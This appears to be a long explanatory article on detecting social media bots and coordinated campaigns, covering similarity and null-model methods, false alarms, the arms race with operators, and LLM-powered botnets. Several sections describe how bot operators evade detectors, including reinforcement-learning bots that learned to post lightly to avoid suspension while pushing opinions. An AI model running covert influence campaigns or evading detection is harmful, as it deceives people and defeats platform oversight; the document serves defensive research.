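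When a platform acts on a mistaken flag, a real person can lose their account and audience. Twitter said in 2022 that it was suspending more than half a million accounts a day. If 1% of those suspensions were mistakes, they would have affected more than 5,000 people every day. The real error rate may have been lower, because Twitter stopped many of these accounts before they did anything visible. Bots are probably far more common among brand-new accounts than among established ones, so flags on new accounts are more reliable. Mistakes are harder to avoid among established users. In a thread reproduced by BNN Bloomberg (2022), Agrawal wrote that many accounts that look fake belong to real people, while some of the most harmful spam accounts look entirely legitimate.

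## Is it easier to detect coordinated groups than single bots?

Coordinated groups are often easier to detect than single bots, because accounts that look ordinary individually can look very unusual together. But a coordination detector estimates whether several accounts act together more than chance would explain, whereas a bot classifier estimates whether an account is automated. The detector can't distinguish a botnet from a paid team or a fan club, and it misses campaigns whose accounts have little in common.

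According to Cresci and colleagues, researchers turned to groups, which they can study without labelled examples, partly because classifiers work badly on unfamiliar accounts.

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2016), in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*, describe a campaign that shows the advantage of looking at groups. A runner-up in Rome's 2014 mayoral election used almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts. The accounts had detailed personal information in their profiles and thousands of real followers, and they posted a few times a day, mostly quotations. But whenever the candidate posted, all of them reposted it within minutes. A single account's repost would not look suspicious, and an earlier detector that judged accounts individually caught only 17% of these bots.

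### From shared links to clusters

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general procedure for finding such groups:

1. Choose a behaviour that independent people would rarely have in common, and record what each account did and when.
2. Drop accounts with too little activity to compare.
3. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
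4. Compute the similarity of each pair of accounts.
5. Keep only the strongest links between accounts, such as the top 0.5%.
6. Find the clusters of accounts that the remaining links connect.

Suppose that two accounts each shared 10 web links, and 8 of the links were the same. Each account becomes a list of numbers, with a 1 for every link it shared and a 0 for every other link in the data. The cosine similarity multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of the lists:

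similarity = 8 / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

A value of 0 means the accounts shared none of the same links, and 1 means they shared the same links in the same proportions.

This calculation treats a link to a front-page story the same as a link to an obscure blog. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, therefore weight each item by ln(1 + *N* / *n*), where *N* is the number of accounts in the data and *n* is the number that shared the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 10 of them shared gets a weight of 6.9, and a link that 5,000 shared gets 1.1. These weights replace the 1s in the lists, which can change the similarity a great deal:

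| The 8 links in common | Each account's other 2 links | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by 10 accounts | Shared by 5,000 accounts | 0.99 |
| Equally popular | Equally popular | 0.80 |
| Shared by 5,000 accounts | Shared by 10 accounts | 0.09 |

The weights make no difference when all the links are equally popular, because they multiply every entry by the same number. The similarity is then 0.8 whether the links were obscure or widely shared, but eight shared links are much weaker evidence of coordination if the links were popular everywhere. Suppose each person following a big news event shares ten articles chosen at random from the same 15. Any two people then have a one-in-six chance of sharing at least eight of the same articles. Among 1,000 people there are about 500,000 pairs, and around 83,000 would reach a similarity of at least 0.8 by coincidence. If people chose from 1,000 articles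 instead, the chance for any one pair would be less than one in a quadrillion.

The last step can also group accounts that never shared the same item. If one account has a strong link to a second, and the second has one to a third, all three end up in the same cluster. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting the clusters by hand.

### Testing whether a similarity is surprising

Silva and colleagues added a statistical test that Pacheco and colleagues, who worked at the same research centre, had proposed as future work. It uses a null model, which describes what the data would look like if accounts chose what to share independently. In principle, the model keeps each account's number of shares and each item's popularity, but shuffles who shared what. In practice, the researchers approximated the shuffling by drawing items at random, and simulated 100,000 similarities for each combination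 of activity levels. The p-value is the share of simulated similarities that are at least as high as the real one:

p = (1 + number of simulated similarities at least as high) / (1 + 100,000)

In data on a Cuban influence campaign, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, but the test gave them very different p-values. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, so its similarity was hard to explain by chance. The more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, because accounts that use hundreds of hashtags tend to use many of the same popular ones. In the simulations, the typical similarity of two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 when each had used 10 hashtags to above 0.9 when each had used 500.

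The researchers computed p-values for how similar each pair of accounts was in reposts, hashtags and links. They multiplied the three values for each pair, then multiplied the results across all of an account's partners to rank the accounts. Two moderately unusual similarities can therefore count for more than one. The signals aren't independent, so the final number is useful only for ranking.

They tested the method on nine campaigns that the platform had attributed to six states. Each campaign was mixed with ordinary accounts that posted about related topics at the same time. The AUC averaged about 0.75 but varied widely. It was 1.00 for a Venezuelan campaign, 0.97 for the Cuban one and 0.34, which is worse than guessing, for one of the Iranian ones.

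### Behaviours that can reveal a group

Shared links are the simplest signal. Giglietto and colleagues looked for Facebook pages that repeatedly posted the same links shortly after one another. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes their reasoning that sharing a link is common, but repeatedly doing so at nearly the same moment is unlikely without coordination. The paper also describes a stricter rule for reposts. To study propaganda against the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria, Pacheco's team linked accounts that reposted the same tweet within ten seconds of its appearance.

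In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco and colleagues compared accounts by everything they had reposted about the White Helmets. They kept the strongest 0.5% of links between accounts and found separate groups promoting messages for and against the organisation. For cryptocurrency scams, they compared the 30-minute intervals in which accounts posted. Some clusters pushed particular coins, apparently to raise the price before selling. Many others posted unrelated spam or advertising, so synchronised posting was evidence of coordination but not of its purpose.

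Images were harder to match because Twitter gave each upload a new address. For the 2019 Hong Kong protests, the researchers summarised each picture by its mix of colours, so copies with slightly different brightness or cropping still matched. They found 315 accounts in three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

Account names can also reveal a group. Twitter let users change their handles, and others could then take the old ones. Pacheco and colleagues found 23 accounts that had taken the same handle within five days, possibly to continue a persona that had been banned. Another six accounts passed around names such as @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt while seeking donations from both sides.

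Cresci and colleagues' "digital DNA" method compares the order of accounts' actions. It encodes each account's history as a string of letters, with A for an original tweet, T for a reply and C for a repost. An account that posts, reposts twice and then replies becomes ACCT. The method then searches for the longest run of letters that a given number of accounts have in common. 400 of the Rome bots shared an identical run of 774 actions.

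To separate bots from people, the method plots the length of this run against the number of accounts that share it. The run gets shorter as the group grows, but it stays long while the group contains only similar bots and drops sharply once people have to be included. Cresci and colleagues placed the boundary at the sharpest drop. This gave 98% precision and 97% recall on a mixture of the Rome bots and people, and 100% precision and 86% recall on a second mixture, with bots that advertised products on Amazon.

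The people in these tests were the same 3,474 who had answered questions for the cresci-2017 dataset. Many of them had tweeted about earthquakes, but that doesn't explain the result, since the strings contain no words. The tests were still favourable to the method, because about half of the accounts were bots and all the bots in each test did the same job. People who only repost also share the string CCCC…, so the method could give more false alarms among less varied users. The result also depends on what the letters represent. When the researchers used them to record whether each tweet contained a link, hashtag, mention or picture, the Amazon bots no longer stood out from people. *Social Fingerprinting* (2017), a follow-up by the same group, developed versions of the method that work with or without labelled accounts.

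Group behaviour can reveal accounts that Botometer would rate as human. Pacheco and colleagues could check bot scores in three of their case studies, and in two, most of the coordinated accounts had low, human-like scores. Some may have been people working together and others bots that Botometer missed. A botnet of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT also stood out because its accounts behaved similarly, according to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*.

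### Adding up uncertain verdicts on messages

Many unreliable judgements about individual messages can also reveal a campaign when combined. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (PLOS ONE, November 2026), Grimme scores each message for signs that AI wrote it, then combines the scores by time, user and topic.

Combining a detector's results across many posts can reveal a campaign even when many of the individual results are wrong. Suppose a topic gets 1,000 posts an hour, and a detector catches 80% of AI-written posts but also flags 10% of posts by people. In an hour without AI-written posts, it flags about 100, give or take 10. If a campaign writes 200 of the 1,000 posts, the detector flags 160 of those and 80 of the other 800. The total of 240 is far outside the normal range, even though a third of the flagged posts are by people. If the campaign writes only 20 posts,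 the total is about 114, which could happen by chance.

*Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same group, also concluded that unreliable classifiers could still reveal a campaign if it spread a lot of artificial content at once.

The 2026 study's controlled tests mixed messages written by GPT into real social media streams. RoBERTa, the small language model that Qiao and colleagues also tested, was the strongest of several message detectors. In simulations, combining the scores revealed clear patterns of small campaigns.

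In data from the 2024 US presidential election, the method detected a growing number of AI-written posts and signs that users were coordinating, both at particular times and around new topics. This is weaker evidence than the controlled tests, because nobody knows which election posts belonged to campaigns. Some of the increase could have come from ordinary people who used AI to write their own posts, and a news event can make many people post about the same topic at once.

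### Fans, activists and newsrooms also coordinate

Real people often do the same things at the same time, and coordination detectors flag them too. Pacheco and colleagues give the example of news sites whose share buttons fill in the same message for every reader. Members of a social movement may also agree to use the same hashtags to draw attention to their cause.

The largest coordinated group that a detector finds can be an open campaign. Using data from October to December 2018, around the US midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. They found 1,809 such accounts. On the one day they describe in detail, the largest of 32 groups had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump. The app tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The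 posts were automated and coordinated, but the accounts were apparently taking part in an open campaign for gun control.

A null model doesn't solve this problem. Silva and colleagues' model accounts for how active people are and how popular items are, but not for people's interests. Two supporters of the same small football club may share many links that hardly anyone else shares, so their similarity would be very unlikely under the model.

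*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* found very similar patterns of coordination in many countries' astroturfing campaigns, which imitate grassroots support. The study attributes the similarity to paid workers' lack of interest in the cause, which leads many of them to put little effort into creating distinct personas or varying what their accounts do. These patterns can help distinguish paid campaigns from real movements, but they should help most with badly run campaigns, since a better-paid or more committed team could avoid them.

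### How often coordination detectors raise false alarms

False alarms are hard to count in real data because nobody knows which accounts are coordinated. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, avoided this problem by planting campaigns in a collection of up to 195 real Telegram channels that covered conflicts in the Middle East. A language model wrote the campaigns' posts to promote fictional stories. One detector compared the meaning of posts, even across languages. The researchers set its threshold so that it caught 80% of the planted channels.

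When each channel in a campaign promoted the story four times a day, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the ordinary channels, or less than one channel. In a quieter campaign, ten channels each promoted the story once a day in their own style. The detector correctly flagged 8 of the ten campaign channels, but it also wrongly flagged 16.6% of the ordinary channels, or about 32. An analyst who checked only the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign.

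The detector made more mistakes with some kinds of channels than others. In the quiet campaign, it flagged 30% of channels that promote alternative views of geopolitics, 29% of channels that collect public reports about the wars, and 27% of channels aligned with Iran. It flagged 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Many of the wrongly flagged channels were news aggregators that relayed reports from the same agencies, or state-aligned outlets that repeated each other.

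Another detector, which looked for overlapping words, had a different bias. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, it flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The sample had only eight Israeli channels, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that a platform's choice of detector could affect which political side it flags more often.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a simulated version of the network, where language models played the ordinary channels. Some of these channels repeated the planted stories, and the detector flagged several of them as members of the campaign. The simulated channels were so alike that every detector failed, so the results are weak evidence about real platforms. But people who come to believe a campaign's message and repeat it probably also become harder to distinguish from the campaign's members.

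### Thresholds, missing data and loosely connected accounts

Researchers have to decide how similar accounts must be to count as coordinated, and no threshold is obviously right. If they always keep the strongest 1% of links, they will find clusters even in data with no campaign. A significance test also requires judgement, because its result depends on the chosen null model. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) found that looser null models allow more random variation, so more real connections fail the test.

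Significance tests do not always help. *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2025) studied users who were already similar because of how the researchers had selected them, so an ordinary significance test would have classed almost all of them as coordinated. The researchers instead raised the threshold step by step and looked for the points at which the network broke into separate parts.

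A moderate change in threshold can alter the size of a coordinated group without much changing its makeup. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) classed the most central 1% of accounts in its network as coordinated, then repeated the analysis with 0.5% and 2%. The group grew or shrank, but it remained a single connected network in which more than 95% of accounts were contrarians. The number of coordinated accounts therefore depended mostly on the researchers' choice of threshold, and was less reliable than the description of who they were. *Attentional DoS* (2026) notes that other researchers avoid a cutoff by measuring coordination as a matter of degree.

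A strict threshold also misses accounts that work together only loosely. If each account in a campaign shared one or two of the same links and filled the rest of its feed with unrelated posts, every pair would have a low similarity. Accounts that post little can also be missed. Silva and colleagues scored only accounts with at least ten suitable posts of one kind, and required them to have used at least ten different items that other accounts also used. Only about half of the campaign accounts, 4,937 of 9,822, passed these filters. For one of the Iranian campaigns, 227 of 2,519 did. The average AUC of 0.75 covers only the accounts that passed, so it greatly understates how many campaign accounts the method missed.

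Detecting coordination also takes much more data than judging one account. A researcher can check a single bot from its profile and recent posts, but has to collect the posts of many other accounts to find its partners and learn which items are popular. Even a fairly large sample can be too small. For the two accounts with eight links in common, a random 10% sample of posts has only a 1% chance of including a given link from both accounts, so it would contain an average of 0.08 matching links. Since X ended free access for researchers, few outsiders can collect a complete enough record.

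Campaigns can also spread across several platforms. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, found substantial coordination within and between platforms before the 2024 US election, much of it promoting highly partisan, conspiratorial or low-credibility content. A detector with every post from one platform, but no data from others, could still miss the links between accounts on different platforms.

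## What happens when bots adapt to the detector?

When operators work out which signals a detector uses, they change their bots and the detector becomes less accurate. Researchers then look for other signals, and the operators adapt again. Detection can still do some good, because each change requires money or time, or reduces the bots' reach. Operators tend to start with what is easy to change, such as the wording of posts, and leave harder things, such as an account's age, until last.

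### From crude spam to convincing profiles

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes three waves of bots. The first lasted until about 2011 and consisted of simple accounts with few followers, few posts and clear signs of automation. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2026), a review first published in 2023, lists the signals that early detectors used against them, such as very frequent posting, repetitive text, and following many more accounts than followed them back.

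Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2013), in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, studied spammers who had adapted to detectors. They collected about 486,000 Twitter accounts, looked for links to malicious websites in their posts, checked the worst offenders by hand and identified 2,060 spammers. They then rebuilt four published detectors and tested them on these accounts. The best missed about a quarter of the spammers and the worst about 40%. Spammers had gained followers, varied their wording and mixed harmless posts in with the spam, so follower counts and repeated text were no longer reliable signals.

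The researchers responded with ten new features that they expected would be harder for operators to control, such as the popularity of the accounts a user follows. A random forest with eight existing features caught 74% of the spammers and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the other accounts. With the new features added, it caught 85% and wrongly flagged 0.4%.

That detector failed against the third wave of bots. Cresci dates this wave from about 2016, although some of the best-studied examples are older. These bots, like the ones in the Rome election, had complete profiles and posted at a human pace. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, trained a copy of Yang, Harkreader and Gu's classifier on its original data. It caught 17% of the Rome bots and 41% of a group that advertised products on Amazon. An early version of Botometer also missed most of the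 Rome bots, catching 21%, but it caught 95% of the Amazon ones.

Twitter also did badly against third-wave bots. It had suspended only 180 of 4,918 (4%) when Cresci and colleagues checked which accounts still existed, compared with about 60% of the older kinds. This contrast exaggerates how unusual the newer bots were, because nearly all the suspended older accounts were fake followers bought in bulk, which were crude and easy to remove. Twitter had suspended only 9% of another older group, 1,000 spammers from around 2009 that were not especially sophisticated.

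The researchers also paid 247 Twitter users to classify 4,428 accounts as spambots or genuine. Three people judged each account, and the majority was right about 92% of the genuine accounts and 91% of the older spambots, but only 24% of the third-wave bots. The first two figures are high partly because participants had to pass a test made mostly of older spambots and genuine accounts. Among the third-wave bots, people recognised 51% of those in the Amazon campaign but only 8% of those in the Rome campaign.

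Cresci and colleagues had identified these bots by comparing accounts with each other instead of judging them one at a time. New detectors increasingly used this approach. Cresci classified 236 published detectors and found that 2018 was the first year in which new detectors that examine groups of accounts outnumbered those that examine single accounts.

Operators can also adapt to group detection by coordinating their accounts less, but the accounts then amplify the campaign's message less, because botnets work by having many accounts push the same thing at once.

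### Why detectors are usually a step behind

Cresci argues that researchers and platforms mostly react. They notice accounts that existing tools miss, collect examples and build a new detector, while the bots operate largely freely. *Developments in the arms race between social bots and AI countermeasures* (2019) uses Botometer to show why detectors need continual updates.

Standard machine learning assumes that future data will resemble the training data and that nobody is trying to cause errors. Neither assumption holds in bot detection, so detectors can become less accurate over time even if their makers collected and labelled the original data perfectly.

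Cresci favors having researchers attack their own detectors first. They can build or simulate new kinds of bots, see which ones get through and retrain the detector on them. A generative adversarial network automates this with two neural networks that train against each other. One produces imitation accounts, the other tries to distinguish them from real ones, and each learns from the other's improvements.

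Training detectors against simulated bots would shorten the delay if those bots resembled the ones operators build next. Researchers can't check that in advance, and Cresci lists this as an unsolved problem. A detector trained against unrealistic simulations might get better only at catching simulated bots.

### What it costs to change a signal

Yang, Harkreader and Gu proposed a simple way to think about which features will last. The robustness of a feature is what it costs the operator to evade it minus the profit from doing so:

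robustness = cost of evasion − profit

At the time, a spammer could spend about $50 on enough followers for an account to follow 2,000 others without breaching a Twitter limit. If each account it follows earns the spammer 5 cents on average, the profit is $100. The robustness of a rule based on follower numbers is then $50 − $100 = −$50, so the spammer will pay to get around it. At 1 cent each, the robustness would be $50 − $20 = $30, and the spammer would do better to give up.

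They rated about 25 features as low, medium or high in robustness. The table gives some of them.

| Feature | What limits the operator | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Links, hashtags and repeated wording | Almost nothing, since software can vary the posts | Low |
| Posting rate | Fewer posts mean less spam | Low |
| Number of followers | A small payment | Low |
| Ratio of followed accounts to followers | A payment that grows with the number followed | Medium |
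| Share of followed accounts that follow back | Other people's decisions | Medium |
| Account age | The price of an old account | High |
| Position in the follower network | Other people's decisions across the network | High |

All seven text features got the lowest rating. The ratings are judgements, because the researchers had no good data on what spammers earn or what losing an account costs them. Still, the ratings fit what happened next fairly well. Third-wave bots had varied text and full profiles, but they could still be detected because they acted together.

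New accounts are now very cheap. The University of Cambridge runs an index that tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message on more than 500 platforms. The sellers use SIM farms, which hold large numbers of phone cards. According to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost*, one verification costs about 8 US cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X or Instagram and 11 cents for TikTok. At those prices, verifying 1,000 X accounts would cost about $100. The operator still has to run the accounts and replace any the platform removes.

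A platform's defences can make fake engagement less worth buying. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, tested how much of it reached posts on different platforms. Advertising posts on Instagram received 340% of the expected number of fake comments within 72 hours. The figure was about 25% on X, 21% on YouTube and zero on TikTok. Some of the difference could come from the sellers, but an operator pays for failed deliveries either way.

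### Old accounts for sale

Bot operators can't change the date on which a platform created an account, but they can evade detectors that rely on account age by buying or stealing an old account. Yang, Harkreader and Gu recognised this but thought it too expensive for most spammers, citing a bid of $1,550 for one account with about 1,390 followers. That is a single price from more than a decade ago. First Draft has since found firms selling aged accounts in bulk, and the average price is probably much lower.

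A stolen account is even more useful to an operator because it comes with a real history and real followers. Features that measure account age, followers or profile details would describe the previous owner.

Cresci describes a detector that instead learns each account's usual behaviour and flags sharp departures from it. It would flag an account that posted about gardening for six years and then posted only political slogans. It might also flag a real gardener who becomes interested in politics during an election campaign, and an operator could evade it by making the change gradually.

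A newer approach looks at how an account behaves and ignores what it writes. In *Beyond content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) treat each user's activity as a series of decisions and try to recognise the pattern behind them. They applied this method to 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency. The agency's staff ran accounts by hand, so the method may also help detect accounts run by people, which a bot detector would correctly ignore. However, the data come from 2015 to 2018, and those operators were not trying to evade this kind of analysis.

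### Does account history survive when the text changes?

In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, independent researcher Gaurang Katyal tested whether signals that are harder to fake stay useful for longer. He used 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One random forest used 24 features of the account's history and profile, such as its age, followers and the digits in its name. Another used 12 text features from the account's biography and a single post.

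The history model had an AUC of 0.977 and the text model 0.830. Combining them gave an AUC of 0.981, so the text added almost nothing. At a threshold of 0.5, the history model wrongly flagged 3.4% of people and the text model 13%.

Katyal then made the bots' posts look more human by reducing links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters to human levels. The text model's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785 on the test accounts. In a harsher test, he replaced the bots' text features with values drawn from human accounts, and the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The history model's AUC stayed at 0.981 in both tests.

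Rewriting the text could not have affected the history model, because none of its features depend on the text. The experiment therefore measures how much rewriting hurts a text model, but provides little evidence of how well account history would hold up against an operator who attacked it directly. Katyal didn't test purchased accounts, and he simulated the rewriting without a language model. The text model was also weak to begin with, because it counted things like links and words in one post, while a serious text detector would analyze hundreds of posts.

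The dataset also makes account history look more useful than it probably is. Twitter had verified 46% of the humans and only 1% of the bots, which suggests that whoever collected the accounts included many well-known people. When Katyal left out the whole group of profile features that includes the verified badge, the AUC dropped by only about 0.001. But removing the badge wouldn't solve the problem, because famous people also have old accounts and many followers. Judging from the averages Katyal reports, a typical human in the data had roughly 10,000 followers and a typical bot fewer than 200. The model may have partly learned to distinguish celebrities from everyone else.

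Katyal's only check on other data supports the same conclusion. He scored 100 accounts from a public sample of TwiBot-20, and 16 came out above 0.5. He took this as a sign that the model transfers, because the highest-scoring accounts looked like bots. The sample has no labels, but about 56% of the accounts in TwiBot-20's test data are bots. If the sample has a similar mix, the model missed at least 40 of 56 bots.

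The experiment still supports the narrower claim that a detector should not depend on text alone. The 0.977 result is weaker evidence that account history is enough.

### Bots that learn what gets them caught

So far, bot operators have noticed when their bots were disappearing and changed them. Software can now do some of this work. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes AI agents that learn which posts work and copy each other's successes, which older scripted bots could not do.

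The best experiment on real people used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more points. Kumar, La Gatta and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement-Learning Based Covert Social Influence Operations*, recruited 225 Americans to use DartPost, a research platform that resembles Twitter, for half an hour a day over five days. They also added 80 bots to the platform.

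The bots belonged to four campaigns of 20. Each campaign promoted one position: that the US government had responded adequately to COVID-19, that it should tax large fortunes, that anyone who wants Medicare should be able to get it, or that genetically modified food is safe. One program ran each campaign and decided when its bots should post, like, follow or do nothing. It started with five active bots and could bring in the other 15 as replacements.

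A campaign's program earned points when its bots gained human followers or shifted the opinions expressed by the accounts around them. It lost points when the platform's detector suspended a bot. The detector was a random forest that examined behaviour such as posting frequency. The researchers trained the programs on simulated users before the experiment.

An invented example shows how the scoring leads to evasion. Suppose that posting heavily earns a bot 5 points of influence but carries a 30% risk of suspension, which subtracts 20 points. Its average score is 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −1. If posting lightly earns 2 points with a 2% risk, the average is 2 − 0.02 × 20 = 1.6, so the program will learn to post lightly. The detector then catches fewer bots, but it has also made them less influential, a benefit that a count of suspended accounts would not show.

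Kumar and colleagues found that the programs balanced influence against the risk of discovery. The experiment did not include bots that couldn't learn for comparison, so it can't show how much learning helped the programs evade detection.

### How well people spotted the bots

At the end of each day, the participants listed accounts they suspected were bots. They could earn a bonus for accuracy but got no feedback on whether they were right. La Gatta et al. analysed these reports. Only 86 of the 225 recruits actively used the platform, and 32 of them took part every day.

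Classifying every account with at least one report as a bot gave a precision of 0.575 and a recall of 0.525. Giving more weight to reports from more accurate participants raised precision to 0.672 and lowered recall slightly, to 0.513. These figures imply that the weighted method wrongly flagged 11 fewer people and missed one more bot.

The higher figure is inflated because La Gatta et al. weighted each participant's reports by an accuracy score calculated from the correct answers for the same accounts. They suggest that a platform could estimate reliability through regular audits, which is plausible, but it would have to use past reports to judge new ones. The precision of 0.575 is a safer estimate of what pooled reports achieve when each participant's accuracy is unknown.

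Both figures also depend on which accounts the researchers counted. They say they assessed people's judgments of all 305 accounts, of which 26% were bots. The published precision, recall and accuracy instead fit 166 accounts, the 80 bots and 86 humans, which matches the number of active participants. Leaving out people who never used the platform is reasonable, since there was little to judge, but it means bots made up nearly half of the test.

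On those numbers, the weighted reports wrongly flagged 20 of 86 people, or 23%. If users made errors at the same rates on a platform where 5% of accounts were bots, only about 10% of the accounts they flagged would be bots. Real users report far less than study participants who are asked for a list every day, so the error rates could be quite different. Reports would still need other evidence to support them.

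Several people could report the same account and still be wrong. Of the accounts with one report, 47% were bots, compared with 63% of those with two. But when La Gatta et al. required at least five reports, precision was 60.8%, which works out to 14 bots and nine real people.

Recall was low mainly because nobody reported most accounts. Of the 228 that received no report, 38 were bots. Participants may have looked at some of them and thought they were human, but they probably never examined many of the others.

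Practice didn't measurably help. The participants made only five reports on the first day, all wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed from the second day to the fifth. But five days without feedback is a weak test of whether people can learn. La Gatta et al. cite earlier work in which a training quiz called Spot the Troll made people better at distinguishing real accounts from inauthentic ones.

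Participants who liked and followed bots more often were better at reporting them. This could mean that contact with bots teaches people what to look for, or that people who saw more bots had more to report. It is less clear whether attention from bots helped. The paper's text states that receiving likes from bots improved detection and gaining bot followers did not, but its results table shows the reverse.

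Some groups did much better than others. Native English speakers had an average F1 of 0.516, compared with 0.153 for other participants, and people aged 35 or over scored 0.570, compared with 0.344 for younger people. Oddly, people without a master's degree scored 0.542, while those with one scored 0.068. Only 14 participants had no master's degree. The other 72 reported a master's or higher, a surprisingly large share for an online panel, so some may have answered carelessly or untruthfully.

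### How well the software did

La Gatta et al. then ran detectors trained on TwiBot-20, cresci-2017 and the 2011 decoy data. They also tried open language models given a few examples in the prompt. Their figures are consistent with 156 accounts, 80 of them bots, so a detector that flagged every account as a bot would have a precision of 0.513.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
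| Participants, weighted by accuracy | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.645 |
| Participants, any report | 0.575 | 0.525 | 0.584 |
| BotBuster, trained on TwiBot-20 | 0.564 | 0.600 | 0.558 |
| Random forest, trained on TwiBot-20 | 0.491 | 0.650 | 0.474 |
| Random forest, trained on the decoy data | 0.513 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| Mistral 24B, a language model | 0.513 | 0.950 | 0.513 |

The random forest trained on the decoy data flagged every account, and Mistral 24B flagged nearly all of them. BotBuster, which combines several specialised models, did slightly better than guessing, though it had correctly classified 82% of the accounts in TwiBot-20 itself.

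The learning bots had trained to evade only the random forest, but BotBuster and the language models also did badly. This suggests that much of the failure came from unfamiliar accounts rather than from the bots' learning. Detectors do about as badly on many older datasets whose bots did not learn. An experiment that ran scripted bots and learning bots on the same platform could separate the two explanations.

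### Do people and software make a good team?

People and software agreed on whether an account was a bot in only 46% to 55% of cases, about what chance would produce. La Gatta et al. interpret this as a sign that they detect different things and could complement each other. But two poor detectors can also disagree because both are often wrong, so the better test is whether combining them improves the results.

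For that test, the researchers first retrained the detectors on accounts from the experiment, using five-fold cross-validation. Retraining raised the random forest's F1 from 0.559 to 0.723, and that of Llama 70B, a language model, from 0.484 to 0.749. It also changed what the test measured, since the detectors had now seen labelled bots from the same campaigns. A platform could retrain its detectors this way only after finding part of a campaign by other means.

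They then tried several ways of combining the verdicts. Late fusion, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities from each source, gave the best precision.

| Combination | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, software only | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.745 | 0.777 |
| Late fusion, software and people | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.761 | 0.795 |

Software alone and software combined with human reports each caught 54 of the 80 bots. Software alone wrongly flagged 11 people and the combination wrongly flagged eight, so the whole improvement came from three accounts out of 166. That could easily be luck, and the human reports were still weighted using the correct answers.

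La Gatta et al. also recommend meta voting, which takes a vote among all possible groups of people and detectors. They report an F1 of 0.801, the highest of any method. But F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall, which they report as 0.741 and 0.746. The correct value is about 0.74, which is no better than late fusion without people. The evidence that human reports improve a well-trained detector is therefore weak, although the reports may still help when the only available detector was trained on different data.

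Human reports could also help by supplying labels for retraining. In one test, the researchers updated detectors each day with the accounts that participants had reported on previous days. Compared with a version that was not retrained, Llama 70B's F1 was lower on days two and three but 20% higher by the fourth day. Retraining a detector on its own confident predictions helped by 3% at most and sometimes made it worse, probably because it repeated its own mistakes.

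Retraining the detector on human reports sometimes worked better than retraining it on correct labels. The correct labels covered only accounts that the detector had already classified correctly, so they did little to correct its mistakes, while people reported some of the bots it had missed. Using the reports again depended on weighting them by each person's known accuracy, so a platform would first need to find out which of its users are good at spotting bots.

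## Can detectors catch bots whose posts are written by a language model?

Detectors can sometimes catch these bots, mainly when there are many posts from each account or when the accounts visibly work together. They do much worse with a single short post. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and one botnet that researchers found in 2023, so it is unclear how well detectors would do against bots that operators can build today.

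### What a language model hides and what it leaves

Older bots usually copied their text or filled in templates, so detectors could look for repeated wording, a small vocabulary and odd grammar. A large language model can write a different fluent post every time, reply to what someone else has said and invent a believable biography. Switching from templates to a language model therefore cheaply removes most of these clues.

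A language model builds sentences by choosing likely next words, so its writing tends to be a little more predictable than a person's. A detector can look for this by running a post through its own language model and measuring how predictable each word is. This works better on an essay than on a tweet, because short, common phrases such as "thank you" are predictable whoever writes them. In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text, and its web page accepted only texts of at least 1,000 characters. The company later withdrew the classifier as unreliable.

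Using a language model also doesn't change an account's age or purpose. If an operator runs a thousand accounts to promote a website, the accounts still have to link to it, however varied their posts are. Operators also make mistakes, one of which exposed the best-documented botnet of this kind.

### A botnet that posted ChatGPT's refusals

Early versions of ChatGPT often used the phrase "as an AI language model" when declining a request. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

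Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, which is unrelated to the news outlet fox8.com. All three sites had the same internet address, copied articles from established publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of these sites, and the researchers named this group the fox8 botnet. Its accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency.

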